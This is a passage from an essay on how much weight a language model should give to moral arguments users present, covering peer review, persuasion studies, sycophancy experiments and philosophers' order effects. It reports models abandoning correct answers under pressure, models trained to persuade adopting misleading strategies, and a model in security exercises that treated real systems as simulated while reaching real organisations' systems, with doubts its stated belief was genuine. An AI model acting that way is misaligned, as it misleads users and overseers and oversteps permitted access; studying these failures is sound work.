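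| Scrutiny ratio | Posterior with 30% careful senders | Posterior with 90% careful senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 10.7% | 24.5% |
| 90 | 54.5% | 76.5% |
| 1,000 | 93.0% | 97.3% |

The objection that the source shouldn't matter is partly right. As the bottom row shows, the mix of senders makes little difference if the checker is nearly perfect. But most people and models are less reliable checkers on philosophical questions, and for them the mix can more than double the final probability.

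Careless senders also send a disproportionate share of the arguments for false conclusions that arrive. In the 90% case, they are a tenth of all senders but send about 36% of these arguments (0.1 of the 0.28).

A model that knew which group a sender belonged to could use a ratio of 5 for a careful sender and 1 for anyone else. Without that knowledge, it has to use the average for everyone, which gives a careful philosopher's argument too little weight and a careless stranger's too much.

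The ratio can fall below 1. Suppose 30% of senders are careful, 30% are careless, and the remaining 40% are testers who send only arguments for false conclusions. Then 60% of the arguments for true conclusions arrive and 76% of those for false ones. The ratio is about 0.8, so receiving the argument is slight evidence against its conclusion.

The real mix is hard to measure because transcripts often don't show whether people believed the arguments they wrote or how many others they had discarded first. Researchers could still count the moral arguments in large collections of real conversations with models. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of the values that come up in such conversations, cites two collections of about a million conversations each.

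The number of arguments each person sends also matters. If one persistent user tries the same argument in twenty fresh conversations, that user accounts for twenty of the arguments the model receives. Careful people's share of the arguments could therefore be much smaller than their share of the users.

### What philosophy journals select for

The comparison so far favours the philosopher, whose arguments have mostly passed through an editor and referees. How much this helps depends on what journals select for. They do reject many papers. Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025) reports that *The Journal of Philosophy* received 403 submissions in the first half of 2025. By 1 July it had rejected 255 of them, 192 without comments from referees, and accepted one. The single acceptance understates how many papers the journal accepts, because it leaves out those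 submitted in 2024 and accepted in 2025, and another 108 submissions were still under consideration.

A high rejection rate doesn't show that the accepted papers have true conclusions. An article quoted in Daily Nous' *Quality Control, Methodological Bias, and Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy* describes peer review as weeding out work that is not "sound, significant or novel". Only soundness is directly about whether the argument works. The same article argues that mainstream journals also favour one approach to philosophy through their standards of rigour and clarity.

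Referees don't necessarily aim to pick true conclusions either. In Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing* (2023), one referee reports disagreeing substantially, in some way, with most of the papers they had recommended for publication. The referee also tries to look for novel arguments. This is one person's account, but the approach is sensible, because a field would learn very little if referees only passed papers they agreed with.

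A preference for novelty doesn't by itself lower the selection ratio. If a journal rejects half of all papers as unoriginal, regardless of whether their conclusions are true, it removes the same share of true and false conclusions, so the ratio doesn't change. The preference lowers the prior odds instead, because surprising claims are usually less likely to be true.

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers with surprising conclusions, 50 of which are true. It accepts 40% of the papers with true conclusions and 10% of the others, so it prints 20 papers with true conclusions and 95 with false ones. The journal's selection ratio is 4, slightly better than that of the 90% careful senders, but about five in six of the surprising conclusions it prints are false.

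The preference for new arguments also skews the published literature as a whole. A new argument that nothing is morally wrong can make a good paper, but a paper arguing that cruelty is wrong has to say something new about why. The number of papers for and against error theory therefore reflects what is publishable as well as what is plausible.

Some incentives might make peer review a weaker filter. *Academic Journals, Incentives, and the Quality of Peer Review* uses a mathematical model to compare two kinds of journal, one that aims to publish the best papers and one that aims for a high rejection rate. Both set very high standards while tolerating a good deal of error in their reviews. But the second needs mediocre papers to reject, and authors only submit those if they have some chance of being accepted. It therefore gains by making its decisions less accurate, and ends up publishing worse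 papers. The model shows how such an incentive would work, but not how many philosophy journals have it.

Basu, in *Against Publishing Without Belief*, compares academics with journalists because both need to publish, and that need can corrupt their work. If philosophers sometimes publish arguments whose conclusions they don't believe, an author's name on a paper is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems.

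Philosophers also have reason to discount arguments they can't refute, including published ones. Their advantage over a deployed model is that they know roughly how an argument was selected. They know which journals are strict, and that a startling conclusion may have helped a paper get published.

If a user pastes a published article into a chat without altering it, the model gets some benefit from the journal's refereeing. But the user has also filtered what the model sees by choosing that article over the replies to it.

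### Who is left after several rounds of argument

Whoever is arguing with the model may also appeal to other people's opinions, for example by saying that most people who have studied the argument closely accept it. The economist Philip Trammell explains in a blog post why this can be true of a bad argument.

Suppose people hear an unusual claim, such as that a certain religion is true, and a first round of arguments for it. How convincing each person finds the arguments depends partly on their strength and partly on chance. Most of those who aren't convinced lose interest and leave. The others raise their remaining objections, hear a second round of arguments in reply, and the process repeats. After several rounds, most of the people still involved are believers. Only they have heard the later arguments, but they are also the people the earlier arguments happened to persuade. If a random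 group had heard all the arguments, most of them might have rejected the claim.

The effect is stronger when an argument has many plausible steps. Suppose, again for illustration, that 1,000 people go through the six steps about error theory, and that 80% of those still listening accept each step. About 262 people accept all six. The other 738, nearly three quarters of the original group, drop out at different steps, with 200 leaving at the first, 160 at the second, and so on. The believers can still correctly say that most of the people who heard all six steps, 262 out of about 328, accept the argument. They can also tell any particular sceptic that four in five people who considered the disputed step accepted it.

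Agreement within the group is weak evidence for the claim, because the same filtering would produce agreement whether the claim was true or false. The believers could still be right, since a small group that has studied a subject closely is sometimes right when everybody else is wrong.

Trammell's point also limits how far anyone can follow Michael Huemer's advice to rely on specialists, because people who find a subject's basic assumptions implausible rarely spend a career on it. In academic philosophy, critics can also build careers and publish their objections in journals, which partly remedies this problem.

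The people who bring arguments to a model are a similarly selected group. Someone who types out six careful steps has probably gone through them all, and is more likely than a random person to have been convinced. People who stopped at step 2 usually don't write to the model to explain why. The sender's confidence, even if sincere, therefore adds little support for the argument.

### Senders who only want to persuade

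Careless senders pass on any argument they find convincing, while a sender who cares only about persuading looks for arguments the listener will find convincing. This can lower the scrutiny ratio as well as the selection ratio. The more such a sender knows about which mistakes a model misses, the more likely the model is to accept a bad argument.

AI developers can train programs to do this. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained language models to change a receiver's beliefs. In one set of tasks, named after London's Old Bailey criminal court, the model had three turns and could only choose from a fixed body of evidence. Its reward was the receiver's final belief score minus the starting score, plus a small bonus for correct formatting, and did not depend on whether the belief was true.

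The training made the senders use several misleading strategies much more. This happened with different sender models and kinds of persuasion task, and the increase was largest when the receiver was hard to persuade. So a sceptical listener isn't necessarily safe from such a sender, whose easiest way to earn a reward may be to mislead more.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites somewhat encouraging earlier work in which larger models, and models that reason before answering, were harder to persuade. But this resistance is useful only if it is stronger against false claims than against true ones.

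*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) measured both by giving nine models multiple-choice questions on knowledge and reasoning, then presenting arguments for either the right answer or a wrong one over three turns. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, initially answered 56% of the questions correctly. Arguments for wrong answers made it abandon about half of its correct answers, lowering its accuracy to 27%. Arguments for right answers corrected 85% of its mistakes, raising its accuracy to 94%.

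If GPT-4o had ignored everyone, it would have stayed at 56%. As a rough estimate, listening would have improved on that as long as fewer than 57% of the people it talked to were arguing for wrong answers. Newer models probably have a different threshold, and a factual quiz is a poor stand-in for metaethics. Still, even a fairly gullible model can do better by listening than by refusing to, if enough of the people it talks to are trying to help.

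### When suspicion misleads

A model that can't tell who is arguing may start to suspect that the situation is staged. Anthropic described four incidents in 2026 security exercises in which this suspicion was badly mistaken and Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

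One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept describing its surroundings as simulated and treated signs of the real internet as further proof of an elaborate simulation. When other copies of the model were shown the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the record, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. Anthropic called the first copy's reasoning biased and doubted that its stated belief was entirely genuine.

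*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied a separate incident at UK AISI. It also found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking real people were simulated, and it found similar results in models from other developers.

The same mistake is possible in a conversation about ethics. A model that suspects it is being tested may dismiss a sincere user's good argument as a trick. It may also decide that the business partner in the error theory example doesn't exist, and help write the lie because it thinks nobody will receive it.

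## Conceding step by step within one conversation

In Plato's *Republic*, Adeimantus objects to the way Socrates argues. He says that nobody can answer Socrates, but that people who talk with him feel he leads them slightly astray at each step, because they have little skill at asking and answering questions. The small errors add up, and by the end all their old opinions seem overturned. Adeimantus compares them to weak draughts players, whom a better player slowly shuts in until they have no piece to move. They have nothing left to say, "and yet all the time they are in the right".

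Socrates argues that philosophers should rule cities, and Adeimantus objects without claiming to know which step is faulty. He says anyone can see that most people who stay in philosophy past their youth become strange or wicked, and that the best become useless. Socrates accepts this and says he needs a parable to explain how it fits with his conclusion. So a listener who can't refute any single step can still ask how the conclusion fits with what they already know.

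The complaint also describes a risk for language models, because a model's earlier replies are part of the context from which it produces the next one. Suppose that, in the error theory conversation, the model says it can't fault step 3, the premise that no reasons apply to everybody regardless of what they want. That reply is in the context when the user presents step 4, which begins with "so". Failing to fault a premise isn't the same as accepting it, but the user can easily treat it that way. The transcript then reads as though the model has agreed, and another agreement fits it better than a sudden objection.

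Doubts can get lost in the same way. Suppose the model considers each of the first three steps 70% likely to be true, given the ones before it. It could reasonably answer "probably" each time. But the probability that all three are true is only about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so at least one of them is probably false. The model would notice this at step 4 only if it had kept track of its doubts instead of relying on a record of three agreements.

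Words can also change meaning between messages. A model might grant step 6, "there is nothing wrong with deceiving the business partner", only in the weak sense that no moral reason forbids it. Two messages later, the user asks for help with the wording and writes that they have both agreed the deception is justified, although the model never agreed to that.

Taking an argument one step at a time is not a mistake in itself. In mathematics, a checker that examined proofs step by step caught invalid proofs that simpler checkers missed. But that checker was given finished proofs, and nobody treated its failure to flag a step as agreement.

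### Rebut or accept

In *Fear of persuasion*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard tells the economist Robin Hanson that she is happy to read his work but finds it scarier to talk to him. She can set aside an argument she doesn't trust when she reads it, but if she dismisses it to his face, he will ask why and she will have to give a reason. Hanson traces this to a conversational norm that someone who hears a good argument should either rebut it or accept it. Readers can ignore the norm because nobody is watching them.

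Hanson thinks the norm makes most sense in a trial. Each side sees the other's evidence in advance, so a lawyer who has no answer in court can't ask for another week to think. In most conversations, people get no such warning. They can say they need to think about it, but Callard is reluctant to, because she doubts she would ever come back to the question. If a model in an ordinary chat said this, it couldn't follow through, because it does no work between messages.

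Hanson prefers to answer that most arguments show only that one consideration favours a conclusion, such as raising taxes or getting divorced. Listeners can grant that and admit they have no rebuttal without accepting the conclusion, because there may be many other considerations. Callard worries that people could dismiss any argument this way. She also points to considerations that shouldn't change anyone's mind, like the 50 or so absurd reasons she made up against planting more trees for a school assignment. One was that New York would become a "federal tree state" and have to pay for signs saying so. Hanson replies that arguments differ in strength, and that people should be able to say how strong one is.

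The six steps are harder to answer this way because the user presents them as a proof. Hanson grants that a few arguments leave no way out for anyone who accepts them. But a valid argument only shows that its premises can't all be true if its conclusion is false. Reflective equilibrium therefore allows a model to reject step 3 because it is more confident that the deception would be wrong than that step 3 is true. The model only has to avoid assuming that it must agree if it can't give the rebuttal the user asks for.

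Stating its confidence at each step lets a model record a doubt that a plain "yes" leaves out, but it may also make the model concede sooner. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested a related idea on six small or older models. Another model argued for wrong answers over several turns, and after each turn the researchers asked the original question again outside the conversation. The models gave up their answers sooner when they were asked to state their confidence. In the smallest model, Llama 3.2-3B, 82.5% of changes of mind came at the first turn, so there was little gradual erosion to measure.

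### The same counterargument in two settings

A model may concede in conversation just because the user's argument is good. To separate the effect of the argument from that of the setting, Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, showed models the same counterargument in two ways. Eight models first answered 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice sets, which covered common sense, logic, medicine and a range of academic subjects, and gave their reasoning. For each model, the researchers then selected questions on which another model had reasoned to a different answer. They chose the cases so that the original answer was right in about half of them and the other model's answer was right in the rest.

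In one setting, a user gave the rival reasoning in reply to the model's answer. In the other, the model saw the question and both answers side by side in a fresh prompt and had to choose. On average, the models adopted the rival answer 56.1% of the time when it came as a rebuttal and 43.6% when the answers were side by side. The gap was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, at 86.0% versus 56.5%, and smaller for GPT-4.1, at 36.2% versus 26.5%. GPT-4o mini adopted the rival answer less often as a rebuttal than side by side, at 37.6% versus 46.1%.

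Rebuttals that included more of the reasoning persuaded the models more often, but tone could matter more than reasoning. A rival answer worded neutrally and given without reasoning persuaded them 24.1% of the time, while a flat assertion that the answer should be different, also without reasoning, persuaded them 84.5% of the time.

The models gave way less often when their first answer was right. The rival answer was wrong in those cases, so the results allow an estimate of something close to a scrutiny ratio, which is how much more often a model accepts a correct counterargument than an incorrect one. The ratios in the table and the side-by-side figures for right and wrong answers are calculated from Kim and Khashabi's results.

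| How the model met the rival answer | Gave way when it had been right | Gave way when it had been wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with full reasoning | 31.1% | 55.7% | 1.8 |
| User's rebuttal, with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 1.5 |
| User's flat assertion, no reasoning | 75.7% | 92.9% | 1.2 |

The conversational setting made the models' agreement slightly less informative. Their agreement would raise a claim's probability from 50% to about 60% if it came after a rebuttal, and to 64% if it came after a side-by-side reading.

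How much the models' accuracy suffers depends on how often the rebuttals are correct. With half of them correct, as in the experiment, the models would end up with roughly 61% of their answers right after a rebuttal and 62% after a side-by-side reading. The gap is small because models that give way more often also correct more of their mistakes, which nearly offsets the additional correct answers they abandon. If nine rebuttals in ten were wrong and the models gave way at the same rates, they would end up about 56% right after a rebuttal and 68% right after a side-by-side reading. They would have stayed at 90% if they had ignored the rebuttals.

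Some of the gap may come from the chance to reason in writing, because the model was instructed to analyse both lines of reasoning before choosing in the side-by-side setting, but to give only a final letter in the rebuttal setting. Other limitations are that the users were simulated, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and a multiple-choice question has a clear answer, while step 3 of the error theory argument does not.

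### Giving up plain truths

Kim and Khashabi tested a single rebuttal. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) used a sequence of 20 challenges per conversation to try to talk models out of claims that hardly anyone doubts: the Earth is not flat, the Moon landings happened, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, running five conversations per model and claim.

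None of the challenges offered evidence against the claim itself. Some appealed to friendship and trust. Others argued that a model can't really know anything, criticised how the model argued, or used its earlier concessions against it.

All eight of the October models gave way to social pressure alone, usually within three to eight turns. Some of the February models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted that pressure much better, rejecting the user's premises and keeping to the facts even when the user threatened to stop talking to them. But they too eventually gave way, mostly to arguments about whether they were in a position to know things. They first conceded a general point, such as that their confidence only reflects patterns in their training data. Then they accepted that the point applied to the claim under discussion, and finally they withdrew the claim. With the most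 resistant models, the researchers also had to point out the habits of argument the models were using to resist.

The models gave way mostly because of their general concession, which wasn't specifically about Madrid or arithmetic. If a model's training is a reason to doubt its beliefs, it is an equal reason to doubt anything else the model might say, including that the user is right. When two statements in a conversation conflict, a reasoner can give up either one. The models took back 2 + 2 = 4, but they could instead have taken back what they had said about knowledge a few messages earlier.

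Sokol and colleagues report that the models "held when a rebuttal was available and withdrew when it was not". This is Hanson's norm, applied to claims that don't depend on winning a debate. They add that no model, at the point where it gave way, kept the claim while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument. That is partly true by definition, because a model that did so would not have counted as giving way. Models that held out for many turns may have kept their claims in this way.

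These results could make models seem more prone to giving way than they are. A model counted as giving way if it did so in just one of the five runs, whether it endorsed the falsehood or only suspended judgement, and the paper doesn't say how often each happened. Suppose a model gives way in 20% of conversations. If the runs are independent, five of them will include at least one failure about 67% of the time, so a model that usually keeps its position would often be counted the same as one that always gives way. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the conversation ended once a model gave way or continued through all 20 challenges.

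The meaning of a withdrawal is also unclear. The researchers excluded answers that were openly hypothetical, but a model may sometimes play along without saying so. They also didn't test humans. After 20 rounds with someone who won't drop the subject, some people might say that the Earth is flat just to end the conversation, without believing it.

The improvement between October and February suggests that developers can make models less likely to give in under sustained pressure. Sokol and colleagues note that Anthropic later described training Claude Opus 4.7 on synthetic examples meant to reduce sycophancy when users push back. They don't know whether such training would also help against kinds of pressure that the training didn't cover.

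### What builds up in the context

Long conversations can change a model's answers even when nobody is trying to trick it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety-related requests, had each one debate another model for ten rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 with relevant information, the figure rose to 72.7%.

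Some of these changes may have been improvements, since debate is meant to let people change their minds and moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers. But models also changed their answers without a debate. On political questions, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers after reading long texts by political and historical figures, and the other five models changed between 6.7% and 18.4% of theirs. The shifts were mostly smaller when the models did their own web research, perhaps because the research agent kept only short excerpts and summaries.

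A model's stated beliefs and its actions can change at different speeds. In longer persuasion tests with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, stated beliefs moved in the early rounds and then levelled off, while the models' actions, such as which tool they chose for a task, kept changing. A user who checks only what the model says could therefore miss part of the change.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the shifts came from relevant passages in the reading. For each of ten political questions, they blanked out up to 200 sentences closest in meaning to the question. This made no consistent difference. In one test with conservative texts, Grok 4 shifted 90% of the time with the full text and between 83% and 90% of the time with the sentences blanked out. The researchers conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than its specific information about the topic, though they acknowledge that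 similarity in meaning is a rough guide to which sentences matter.

*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) points more towards the content of the arguments. The study gave five models short, simple arguments for one side of 30 disputed historical, political and religious questions. The arguments appeared either as a plain block of text or as a dialogue in which, according to the prompt, the model had already agreed with each one. The dialogue version comes close to testing the effect of past concessions directly, because the agreement was invented and existed only as a record in the context.

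The researcher asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, directly whether it agreed with the one-sided view on each of the 30 questions. It agreed on 1 without any arguments, on 12 after the plain block and on 17 after the dialogue. The invented agreement didn't always make the model more likely to concede. When the question called for a "yes" or "no" instead, the model gave the favoured answer on 18 questions after the plain block and only 5 after the dialogue. Cisneros-Velarde suggests that a dialogue works best with questions that ask for a personal opinion, and a plain block with questions that seem to ask for a fact.

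Cisneros-Velarde tested whether the content of the arguments mattered by replacing them with ones written for other questions. The dialogue had persuaded gpt-oss-120b on 17 questions, but with the replaced arguments the model agreed on only 2, so it wasn't just continuing a run of agreement. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, however, agreed on 12 questions with the right arguments and still on 12 with arguments from another question of the same class, such as another political one. Its answers in that setting seem to have depended more on the record of agreement than on what it had agreed to.

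These results are compatible with the finding about blanked-out sentences. A conservative book is still conservative without its sentences on gun control, while an argument about an unrelated dispute may not indicate which answer should follow. In both cases, the direction of the surrounding text can influence the model's answer, along with any reasons the text contains. In the error theory conversation, that text consists of the user's case and the model's own concessions, unless the model or someone else adds the opposing case.

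### Philosophers and the order of cases

Philosophical training may not stop people's earlier answers from shaping their later ones. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) showed people moral dilemmas in different orders, and the order influenced professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. The experiment tested an argument made in defence of philosophers' judgements, that experiments on laypeople don't show how experts think. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the expertise defence.

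Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, looked for conditions that might make the effect disappear. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the other version, the only way to save the five is to put one person in the boxcar's path, either by pushing that person (Push) or by opening a trapdoor beneath them (Drop).

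People usually think pushing someone is worse than flipping the switch. But participants who had just condemned the push tended to judge the switch more harshly too, so that the two ratings matched. Philosophy professors who specialised in ethics rated the two cases as equally good or bad 26% of the time when the switch case came first, and 56% of the time when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The sample of specialists was small, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the results gave no sign that expertise reduced the effect of order.

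Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long on each case, but the order of the cases affected them as much as it affected the other half. It also affected philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the problem.

Philosophers' views on general principles may be more stable. The doctrine of double effect says that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after one order of cases and 46% after the other. The 2015 study did not reproduce this difference, with 59% endorsing the doctrine when Switch came first and 62% when Switch came second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also doubt that someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who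 helped make the trolley problem famous, would give different answers in different orders, though they found no level of expertise at which the order effect shrank.

These experiments are much milder than the tests on models. Nobody argued with the philosophers, the two cases took a couple of minutes, and thoughtful people disagree about the dilemmas. The results show that one answer can shift the next to match it, even in people trained to notice this, so the difference between models and philosophers is one of degree. They don't show how a philosopher would respond to a long live argument. Unlike a single survey answer, a philosopher's published view also has to hold up when the cases are considered in a different order and by other readers.

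### What a fresh reading would change

A developer or user could give a model the whole argument in a new context, along with the best case against it. That context would contain no record of the model having agreed to anything, and nobody would be demanding a rebuttal. The model would process all six steps together, so it could detect that "nothing wrong" changes its meaning, or that three fairly plausible premises can add up to an implausible argument. Kim and Khashabi similarly recommend that users who want to correct a model start a new session and present the disagreement as a comparison.

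A good opposing case matters as much as the fresh start. If the new context contained only the user's six steps, the model would be reading another one-sided text, and a plain list of arguments was enough to move gpt-oss-120b on many questions. For step 3, a model with a search tool could find the published reply that appeals to reasons for belief. The order of the two cases might still influence the verdict, as it did with the philosophers, but copies of the model could read them in opposite orders, which a philosopher can't do without remembering the first reading.

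A fresh reading would not make the model better at metaethics, so if a premise contains a mistake that the model can't recognise, it will probably miss it in a new context too. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, models that had been right still switched to the wrong answer 31% of the time when they saw both answers side by side. A fresh reading also doesn't change the selection ratio, because the user still chose which argument to send.

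A model that reaches a conclusion one concession at a time in a live chat has some reason to trust it less, because it usually doesn't have most of the advantages of a fresh reading. A philosopher reading a paper at a desk does, but one who has just conceded several points in the discussion after a talk has the same reason for doubt. In both cases the extra doubt comes from how the conversation went, so it should shrink if the argument still looks sound when they read it whole, next to the best reply.

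## Time to think

A philosopher who can't find a mistake in the six steps about moral error theory can put them aside for a month and try again. The month can help in four ways. The philosopher can reason more, for example by testing each premise against many cases. They can forget the exact wording and, on rereading, notice a gap they filled in without thinking the first time. They can learn something new, such as a published reply to step 3, the premise that no reasons apply to everybody regardless of what they want. They may also just be in a different mood.

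Waiting does not by itself help a deployed model, which gets these benefits separately, if at all. It can take more steps by writing out more reasoning before it replies, get a fresh reading immediately in a new context, and get new information from a search tool.

More time can raise the scrutiny ratio. Suppose a reasoner who answers at once accepts 90% of arguments for true conclusions and 40% of those for false ones, a ratio of 2.25. If reflection lowers the 40% to 10% and leaves the 90% unchanged, the ratio rises to 9. For a conclusion with a prior probability of 10% and a selection ratio of 1, an argument accepted at once raises the probability to 20%, and one accepted after reflection raises it to 50%.

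Reflection doesn't help in this way if it only makes the reasoner reject more arguments, good and bad alike.

### Hume after dinner

David Hume argued in the *Treatise of Human Nature* that human reason, followed consistently to its most general principles, undermines itself and leaves no evidence for any belief. In *Conclusion of this book*, the last section of Book 1, he writes that this thought upset him so much that he was ready to regard no opinion as more likely than another. Then he had dinner, played backgammon and enjoyed himself with friends. When he thought of returning to his speculations three or four hours later, they seemed "so cold, and strain'd, and ridiculous" that he couldn't bring himself to continue.

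Hume writes that reason can't dispel his doubts and that nature does it instead, by relaxing or distracting him. He doesn't claim to have found a mistake. His argument seemed cold to him afterward, but this would be evidence against it only if flawed arguments seemed cold more often than sound ones. A long, correct proof in geometry would probably also seem unappealing after an evening of backgammon. Since Hume no longer wanted to go through the reasoning, he didn't check it again.

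His mood also changes back. When he is tired of company and walking alone by a river, he becomes curious again about good and evil and the nature of government. He expects returning good humour, more than the force of reason, to bring him back to philosophy. If an argument seems absurd in one mood and compelling in another, and nothing else has changed, the change of mood is poor evidence for or against the argument.

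Still, there is a case for trusting the calmer judgement. Before dinner, Hume describes himself as confused, frightened and hot in the head, a state John Rawls wanted to exclude when people work out their moral views. A frightened person may check badly, or forget how confident they were in ordinary beliefs before the argument. Dinner can restore that confidence, which belongs in the prior odds. But Hume would have to reread the argument's steps while still calm to find out whether it contains a mistake.

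### Two minutes with a moral argument

*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012) tested whether a short pause helps people tell good moral arguments from bad ones. Participants read a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again and keep it secret. Participants also read either a strong or a weak argument that this was morally acceptable, and some had extra time to reflect before judging the siblings' behavior.

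*Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, a Czech replication by Sýkora, Herec and colleagues, reprints both arguments. The strong one is that disgust at incest probably evolved to prevent the birth of children with a poor chance of survival. Julie and Mark couldn't conceive, so that reason doesn't apply to them, and the disgust can't justify condemning them. The weak one is that sex is the ultimate expression of love, so if more siblings had sex there would be more love in the world.

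In the original experiment, which had 142 participants, the strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only when people had time to reflect. The effect was small, with the combination of argument strength and time accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings that the two factors didn't explain separately. If the result is right, time to reflect protects people from bad arguments and can also make good ones more persuasive, so someone in a hurry might give a good argument too little weight.

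The result hasn't held up in two replications, both covered in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which shares its main title with the original paper. In the first, Sýkora and colleagues tested 347 students in Brno, half of whom had to wait two minutes before answering. On a seven-point scale of acceptability, the strong argument scored 0.15 points higher than the weak one without the wait and 0.14 points higher with it. In the second, which had 717 participants, the strong argument had a very small advantage, and extra time again made no difference.

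The story may be a poor test. More than a third of the students in the first replication gave the lowest possible rating, and Sýkora and colleagues suspect that they had firmer views on incest than the Harvard participants. According to *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, readers also tend not to believe that what the siblings did was harmless. The strong argument deals only with disgust, so someone who spent two minutes thinking about how that night might affect the siblings' relationship could reasonably remain unconvinced.

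Experiments with other dilemmas have found no consistent effect of time either. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, people under time pressure chose the option with the best overall outcome in 48.6% of dilemmas, and people who had to wait chose it in 45.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier studies cited in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* variously found that time pressure made such choices rarer, made them more common or had no effect.

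A short pause alone therefore seems to do little to improve moral judgement. But a philosopher who spends several months on a question also reads, writes and hears objections, and these experiments don't test the effect of that.

### More reasoning before the reply

Researchers can vary a model's thinking time more easily than a person's, by switching its written reasoning on or off. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models try to persuade one another. In one part, the listening model had answered a multiple-choice question correctly, and another model argued for a wrong answer. Switching on the listener's reasoning reduced the persuasion rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the persuader sent only its finished argument, and by 10.4 points when it also sent its written reasoning.

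These figures include only cases in which the listener started out right. A model that had become less likely to change any of its answers, right or wrong, would produce the same result, so the figures don't show that reasoning raised the scrutiny ratio. Zhao, Li and colleagues designed a prompt that tells the listener to look for unsupported claims. It made models harder to mislead, but they warn that it can also prevent useful changes of mind.

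When the researchers replaced the persuader's written reasoning with other text, they found that factors unrelated to the argument's quality also swayed the listeners.

| What the persuader sent with its argument | Listeners persuaded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Its real reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Its conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
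| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

The last row suggests that content had some influence. But a model that is persuaded at least as much by a repeated conclusion as by real reasoning can't be checking the steps very carefully. The study tested models from 2024 and 2025, mostly in single exchanges.

Newer models resist wrong answers very well when they can work out the right one. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight models 200 questions, and after each answer a simulated user pushed a particular response for three more turns. Some questions were logic puzzles in which a model had to combine at least four clues to rule out the user's answer. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 5 ended up adopting the wrong answer in 19.2% of the puzzle conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 12.5%, but neither did so in any of them with reasoning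 at its maximum.

This seems to be because reasoning let the models solve the puzzles, and a model that has found the answer doesn't need to judge how convincing the user sounds. With reasoning off, the eight models gave in to the user in 35.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they couldn't solve, but in only 3.5% of those about hard puzzles they could.

A model can't check step 3 of the error theory argument by working out the answer and comparing it with the user's. Yang and colleagues also tested claims that nobody can verify, again with reasoning off. Models endorsed the user's side in 77.0% of conversations about personal choices but only 13.1% of those about contested policies, where developers train them to stay neutral. Endorsing a personal choice isn't a mistake the way accepting a wrong puzzle answer is, but the gap suggests that when a model can't check a claim, its response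 depends heavily on what its developer trained it to do.

On judgement calls, more reasoning has often made little difference. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 management decisions, each in two versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as a number mentioned beforehand. The effect of these details didn't reliably shrink as the models reasoned more. However, some models never reasoned for long. GPT-5.1 averaged under 120 tokens, or about 90 words, whatever limit Kraishan set. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) also found no systematic difference between medium and high reasoning effort in how much a question's framing swayed models.

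The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, irrelevant numbers had less influence on all five decisions tested, though with so few decisions this could be chance. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), two models acted more in line with their own moral judgement after thinking about what was at stake, and this had a larger effect than a non-moral task of the same length. Letting one of them, OLMo-3, reason up to four times as long did not change its decision in 12 of 16 scenarios.

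Reasoning can also support an answer the model should reject. According to *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), written reasoning makes sycophantic answers less common, but models sometimes use it to make up a justification for agreeing with the user. In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026), versions of the Qwen-3 models that reason before answering were more accurate on medical questions, but they deferred more to the user's suggestion when it appeared to come from an expert.

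### When the first guess sticks

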